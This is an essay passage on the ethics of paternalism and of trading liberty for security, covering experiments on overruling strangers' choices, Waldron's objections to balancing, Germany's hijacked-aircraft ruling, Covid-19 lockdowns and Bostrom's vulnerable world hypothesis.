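Consistent with soft paternalism, people are more willing to leave a choice alone when the person making it is informed. In *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024), 600 students could overrule a stranger's choice between a sure 15 euros and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of 20 euros. About 22 percent did so when the stranger knew nothing about the odds, compared with about 8 percent when the stranger knew them exactly.

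Grossmann then told the students what an uninformed stranger would choose if told the odds, so anyone who wanted to act on hypothetical consent could do so without guessing. Among students who intervened, preferred the sure payment themselves and knew that the stranger did too, 43 of 54 imposed it. But when both the student and the stranger preferred the lottery, only 12 of 23 students imposed the lottery. The other 11 imposed a safe option that neither of them wanted. These numbers are small, but they suggest that protectors may choose safety partly because they don't want to be responsible for a loss. Care staff have a similar reason to be too cautious, because families may blame them for a fall but seldom for boredom.

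A waiting period is a milder way than a ban to protect people from rash decisions, and several American states require one before someone can buy a gun. If protectors mainly want people to think, they should have less need for bans once they can make people wait. Grossmann (2025), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, tested this by having 2,702 Americans make rules for a stranger who could open up to 25 boxes. Each box was worth $20, but one unknown box would wipe out all the winnings. All the rule-makers could limit how many boxes the stranger opened, and one group could also make the stranger wait a day before choosing.

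In this group, 38.7 percent imposed the wait and 64.5 percent still set a limit. Among those who could only set a limit, and whose stranger decided at once, 67.9 percent did so. The difference is too small to be evidence that people replaced limits with waits. The share who restricted the stranger in some way rose to 78 percent. People expected the stranger to take less risk after a delay, so they seem to have used the wait to prevent ordinary haste and the limit to prevent extreme choices.

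The limits were fairly generous. On average, people thought the stranger should open 9.6 boxes but allowed 17.5. Someone who opens 18 boxes has a 72 percent chance of losing everything and wins about $101 on average. Someone who opens seven wins the same on average, with only a 28 percent chance of losing everything. An average limit therefore stops only choices that few people would defend, though a gambler might want the small chance of $360. Each respondent's rule had only about a 1 in 675 chance of applying to a real person, so people may have chosen less carefully than real officials would.

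### Trusting protectors, and counting votes

These experiments are a reason to be wary of well-meaning protectors. Participants gained nothing from restricting strangers, and most in Ambuehl and colleagues' study thought they were helping. Yet they imposed their own ideals and misjudged what others wanted. Officials with good data may do better than amateurs deciding about small payments, but Ambuehl and colleagues point out that paternalistic decisions often fall to voters, managers and junior officials. They should ask the people they protect what they want, and give reasons when they overrule the answer.

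The results also help explain why nudges and information are popular. They attract people who care about freedom of choice as well as people who care only about welfare. But Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber (2017), in *Behavioral Insights All Over the World?*, found that while overwhelming majorities approve of nearly all nudges in some countries, approval is markedly lower in others. They suggested that trust may partly explain the difference.

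However, the people who approve of a restriction are often not the people it restricts. *Free to choose or free to lose* reports that the people a paternalistic policy targets oppose it more than others do, both in Denmark and across nine Western democracies. If 15 of a town's 100 voters smoke and all 15 oppose a smoking ban, but 51 of the other 85 support it, the ban would pass without any smoker's vote.

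A majority gives a law democratic authority, which matters when people disagree. But if the ban wrongs the smokers by overruling them about their own lives, the non-smokers can't waive that complaint for them, any more than Angus's neighbours could have given Malcolm permission to buy up the cigarettes. If 14 of the smokers came to welcome the ban, they would consent only for themselves. The last smoker would still have his complaint, though the town would have a better case for overriding it.

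## Giving up liberty for security against public dangers

If a man with untreated tuberculosis wants to go to the cinema, a quarantine order protects the people he could infect there. Mill's harm principle therefore allows the order, and people who accept the argument from dignity can accept it too. The man can't complain, as the last smoker can, that his neighbours have overruled him about his own health. The same reasoning applies to most measures against terrorism and epidemics. People also can't avoid these dangers alone, in the way that a rider can protect himself by buying a helmet. For example, a cautious train passenger can't stop somebody else from bringing a bomb on board.

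The state can disrespect people without being paternalistic. A surgeon who kills one patient so that his organs can save five others ignores the patient's standing altogether, even though he doesn't overrule the patient's judgment about his own good. This is far worse than making someone wear a seat belt. With public dangers, then, the main question is how much the state may take from some people to protect others.

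### Franklin's line and the image of a balance

Opponents of security laws often quote Benjamin Franklin's remark that people who give up "essential Liberty" for "a little temporary Safety" deserve neither. Wittes (2011) explains in *Against a Crude Balance* that Franklin was writing in 1755 for the Pennsylvania Assembly, which wanted to tax the Penn family's lands to pay for frontier defence, and that the liberty he meant was the Assembly's right to govern itself.

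Today people on both sides of the debate usually picture liberty and security on a pair of scales. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made the idea more precise in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They describe a frontier at which a government can't increase either security or liberty without reducing the other. Short of the frontier, it can increase one without reducing the other, or even increase both. Posner and Vermeule think that advanced democracies rarely overlook such chances, so they conclude that after an attack, when people value security more, a rational government will give up some liberty for more security.

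In practice, governments seem to overlook many security measures that would hardly restrict liberty. Macdonald (2009), in *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy*, notes that as many as nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004 and that 95 percent of them were not inspected. More inspections would have cost money but hardly restricted anyone's civil liberties. A government with a tight budget may even prefer a measure that restricts liberty because it is cheaper.

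Vermeule (2014) later defended the thesis in *Security and Liberty*, arguing that none of its critics undermine it and that some merely redefine liberty as part of security or security as part of liberty. Waldron accepts that liberty and safety can conflict, so his objections don't rely on redefining either word.

### Waldron's objections to balancing

Waldron (2010), in *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, argues that rights are not simply goods to trade, and that a commitment to them means being willing to give up some safety for them. If a right to a trial lapses whenever locking someone up would make others slightly safer, it protects only people whom nobody wants to lock up. Waldron accepts that a very great increase in danger may justify rethinking some rights, but not those that the law treats as absolute, such as the right not to be tortured. Lawmakers made these rights absolute so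 that people would not abandon them in a panic.

Defenders of tough measures often point out that potential victims have rights too. But a right not to be murdered is primarily a claim against murderers. It gives the police a strong reason to stop them but doesn't obviously permit torturing a suspect, just as the passer-by in Darwall's example may not violate A's right merely because B is about to violate C's.

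Waldron also asks who loses the liberty and who gains the safety. When the law makes him wear a seat belt, he loses a little freedom and becomes safer himself. Airport checks are similar, since every passenger puts up with them and benefits. But suppose a passenger sees some Muslim men praying before a flight and complains until the airline removes them. She may feel safer, but they are the ones who have lost something. Waldron cites Nozick, who pointed out that a person may sensibly go to the dentist now to avoid worse pain later, but society is not a single person who can make a sacrifice for its own later benefit.

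Waldron's treatment of seat belts assumes that the driver accepts the bargain. A driver who refuses still loses some liberty and gains safety, but somebody else has made the bargain for him. He can object to paternalism, but unlike the men removed from the flight, he can't complain that the state is using him for other people's benefit.

Unequal measures can also take something away from the people they spare. In his earlier work on safety, Waldron imagines a white American who feels secure because officials detain only people who look Arab. She can no longer attribute her security to being an American, only to her appearance.

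New security powers also create dangers. In July 2005 London police, watching for suspected bombers, shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician who had nothing to do with terrorism. In 2002 American officials arrested Maher Arar, an innocent Canadian engineer, while he was changing planes in New York, and sent him to Syria. Syrian authorities held him for a year in a grave-like cell and beat him with an electrical cable. Waldron stresses that such people lose safety as well as liberty.

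A strong state can also protect liberty. Wittes quotes the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt, who says that British people had fewer rights in 1940 than in 1936, but that this is only half the truth. The relevant comparison is with the rights they would have had in 1940 if their government had given Hitler a free hand. This is a good reason not to treat every new power as a loss of liberty, but it doesn't lessen the harm done to Menezes or Arar.

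Finally, some measures only look effective. In a 2003 essay, Waldron pointed out that after an attack people want to feel that something is being done, and may find a loss of liberty reassuring even if it prevents nothing. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Wittes quotes, thought that the only changes after 2001 that had made flying safer were stronger cockpit doors, passengers who knew they had to fight back, and possibly armed marshals. He called the measures that intruded on privacy "security theater". Other measures can backfire. According to the legal scholar Laura Donohue, coercive questioning in Northern Ireland increased support for republican paramilitaries.

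### Two ways to save six lives

Suppose a city of ten million people expects terrorists to kill ten of them a year. The city could cut the expected deaths to four either by putting everyone through a ten-minute security check once a week or by confining 5,000 members of the minority from which past attackers have come.

| | Weekly check | Confinement |
|---|---|---|
| People restricted | 10,000,000 | 5,000 |
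| Time each person loses in a year | 8 hours 40 minutes | 8,760 hours |
| Total time lost | About 87 million hours | About 44 million hours |
| Expected deaths prevented | 6 | 6 |

Whether a city may lock up 5,000 people can hardly depend on how many other people live there, but it would if we only added up the lost hours. Confinement takes about half as much time in total as the check, so the sum favours confinement. In a city of fewer than about five million people, it would favour the check.

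A defender of balancing could count an hour of confinement as five times as bad as an hour of queueing. Balancing would then favor the check in this city, but it would still favor confinement in any city of more than about 25 million people. Whatever the weight, balancing will justify confining a few people for their whole lives if that spares enough other people a small inconvenience.

The city's inhabitants share both the burden and the benefit of the check. The 5,000 bear the whole burden of confinement, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Even if ten of them are planning attacks, the city locks up 4,990 people for what others intend to do. It also ranks them below their neighbours, who keep their freedom unless there is evidence against them personally. Locking up the ten after a fair trial would not insult the others in this way.

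Fairness doesn't make the check worthwhile, however. It takes up more than 14 million hours of people's time for each life it saves, about 60 times the waking hours in another forty years of life. Unless people hardly mind queuing, they would be right to reject the check and look for something better. Weighing burdens against benefits is still useful for choosing among measures that respect everyone's standing.

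After 2001, Britain adopted a measure rather like the confinement, although it required suspicion of each individual. Parliament let the government detain foreign nationals indefinitely without trial if it suspected them of terrorism. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that this violated the European Convention on Human Rights. As Macdonald explains, the convention lets a state suspend the right to liberty in an emergency, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency. But the government was coping with British suspects without detaining them this way, so the judges concluded that detaining the foreigners could not be necessary.

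Equal treatment is a useful test because people in the majority will think harder about whether a measure is needed if it also applies to them. But the test is not enough, since a government could pass it by locking up British suspects without trial as well as foreign ones.

### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank's tower. The authorities evacuated the city centre and sent up two fighter jets. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed after the authorities met his demands, which included a telephone call to the United States.

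This incident and the attacks of September 2001 led Germany to pass an Aviation Security Act in 2005. It was one of many new security laws, almost all of which curtailed civil rights, according to the legal scholar Lepsius. The Act's most controversial part, Moller (2006) notes in *On treating persons as ends*, allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a passenger plane, but only if someone meant to use the plane to kill people and nothing else would stop it.

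Six people who often flew challenged this power, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared it void, partly on the technical ground that the constitution does not let the federal government use military weapons to prevent disasters. The court also held that shooting down innocent people would violate their right to life and their dignity. It reasoned that hijacked passengers have already lost control of their lives to people who treat them as objects, and that the state would also treat them as objects if it killed them to save people on the ground.

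The court had no such objection to shooting down a plane with only attackers on board. Attackers choose what they do and can save themselves by calling off the attack, so the state treats them as responsible people when it makes them bear the consequences of their choices. The court's idea of dignity therefore allows the state to kill people who create such a threat, but not people who had no part in it.

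The most obvious objection is that the passengers would have died anyway. Suppose a plane with 100 passengers will hit a tower in ten minutes and kill 1,000 people inside. Shooting it down shortens each passenger's life by ten minutes, less than 17 hours in total, and saves everyone in the tower.

The court answered that people on the ground can almost never be sure the passengers are doomed. A pilots' association told the judges that a hijacker's aims can usually only be guessed until the end, and a cabin crew organisation said the situation on board can change within seconds. The man over Frankfurt who had threatened to crash into a tower landed safely. The court added that the constitution protects every life equally, no matter how little time a person has left.

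The point about uncertainty is strong, but it would not apply if officials could somehow be certain. The principle of equal protection would still apply, and it is plainly right in some cases. For example, nobody may kill a patient with an hour to live in order to take his heart. But the people in the tower have equal rights too, so the principle doesn't settle whether the state should let them die.

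The court said that the state would kill the passengers "as a means to save others". This is not quite accurate, because shooting down the plane would save the others just as well if it carried no passengers. A surgeon who takes a patient's heart to save someone else needs the patient, but the air force would rather the passengers were not there. Shooting down the plane is therefore easier to defend than taking the heart, though it still kills people who have done nothing wrong.

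Some people argued that passengers accept the risk of being shot down when they board. The court called this an "entirely preposterous fiction". A better argument would appeal to hypothetical consent, since someone who didn't know whether she would be on the plane or in the tower might well prefer a rule that saves the larger number. But a passenger who refuses to die for the people in the tower hasn't agreed to anything, just as Karl hasn't agreed to a law that would benefit him.

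The judgment is more persuasive as a limit on what laws may authorise than as a verdict on every case. The court did not decide how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway. A minister who was certain that everyone on board was doomed might be right to give it and still wrong the passengers. The court also left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives to stop an attack meant to destroy the state.

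### Covid-19 lockdowns

In the spring of 2020 many governments ordered people to stay at home, with a few exceptions, to slow the spread of Covid-19. The main reason was to protect others. If each infected person infects two more, one case leads to 62 more after five rounds. A healthy woman of 25 ran little risk of dying, so the case for keeping her at home rested almost entirely on the danger to people she might infect. She and a friend could agree to accept the risk of infecting each other, but they could not accept it on behalf of anyone they met afterwards.

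Some rules looked more paternalistic. In March 2020 Turkey ordered people aged 65 and over to stay at home, while younger people, who could also spread the virus, remained freer to go out. The obvious reason is that older people were much more likely to die from it. There was also a non-paternalistic reason, since older patients might fill hospital beds that others needed.

To separate the two, imagine that the hospitals have plenty of room and that a woman of 70 wants to play cards with three friends. All four know the risk and will stay away from everyone else for the next two weeks. The only reason left to keep her at home is her own good, and Feinberg would let her go. In practice, people seldom isolate so carefully, which is why it was hard to make exceptions.

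Many care homes banned visitors. A resident with a few months to live might have preferred to risk infection to see her daughter, but she could not accept that risk on behalf of the resident next door. If the home could have kept the daughter away from everyone else, for example by letting her in through a garden door, it would have needed a better reason to refuse the visit.

Estimates of how many lives lockdowns saved vary widely. Britain's official Covid-19 Inquiry reported in November 2025 that if the first lockdown had begun a week earlier, on 16 March 2020, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by July, a reduction of 48 percent. The figure comes from a model and compares an earlier lockdown with a later one, not with no lockdown. People had also begun to stay at home before the order, so it is hard to say how much compulsion added to what they would have done anyway.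 The inquiry also thought the government might have avoided a lockdown altogether if it had taken milder measures sooner.

One of the best-documented harms was to children's learning. In 2023 the sociologist Bastian Betthäuser and two colleagues combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about 35 percent of a normal school year's learning during the pandemic. Children from poorer families lost more. Illness and worry at home also make it harder to learn, so school closures were not the only cause.

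Children faced little danger from the virus, so closing schools took schooling from them mainly to protect older people. Waldron worries about this kind of trade-off, in which some people give something up for the safety of others. The closures may still have been justified in the first weeks, when nobody knew how much children spread the virus and keeping schools open might have led to many more deaths. But governments owed children a serious effort to make up for the lost schooling afterwards, and had to keep checking whether the closures were still necessary.

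### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Most people survive a terrorist attack or an epidemic, but in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers dangers that might leave hardly anyone with a life worth protecting. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

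Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom says people were lucky, since nobody knew a bomb would require such materials until physicists had worked it out.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over ten years. At present, states can't reliably stop every dangerous individual or make one another cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

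Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this last group. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Punishment wouldn't deter them, so if each of them could destroy a city, states would have to catch them before they acted.

To show what this might require, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software examines the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an officer watches and may ask the wearer for an explanation or send the police. Bostrom argues that a state could not build such a system in the few days between a dangerous discovery and its use, so it might have to build one in advance and keep it mostly switched off.

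The argument from survival is strongest here. A helmet law slightly reduces a risk that is already low, but surveillance in Bostrom's example keeps people from losing nearly everything, including their freedom. It protects people from one another, so it isn't paternalistic. Everyone wears a tag, so it is also more like the weekly check than the confinement of a minority. Even strong defenders of rights leave some room for such cases. Nozick left open whether rights still hold when violating them would prevent a "catastrophic moral horror", and Waldron allows that a very great danger may be a reason to rethink some liberties.

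The argument depends on whether the world is vulnerable. Bostrom considers this an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or the like. He also worries that unlikely, extreme cases are a bad basis for policy. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to build the system today, but it is weaker against Bostrom's point about timing, because a single discovery could create the danger without any earlier trend.

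The system would also have to be extremely accurate. If it caught 99.9 percent of 8,000 people intent on destroying a city, it would miss eight, and each might destroy one. If it also wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, officers would have to investigate eight million people. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Those hundred would be in much the same position as the confined minority. Preventing the loss of another city might justify jailing them for a time, but they would have a serious complaint, and the state would owe them much more than an explanation.

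Surveillance could also cause a disaster. Bostrom acknowledges that it could help despots put down rebellions and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. Suppose civilisation has a 2 percent chance of ruin this century, and mass surveillance would halve that chance but add a 3 percent chance of permanent tyranny. Surveillance would then be worth having only if the tyranny were less than a third as bad as the ruin. Nobody knows the real figures, and Bostrom says he offers no overall judgment for or against such surveillance.

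He also describes narrower precautions. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain biology laboratories, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting people buy machines to make it at home. These measures would restrict a small number of people in one dangerous activity, and nobody else would have to wear a camera, but they would not protect against every possible black ball.
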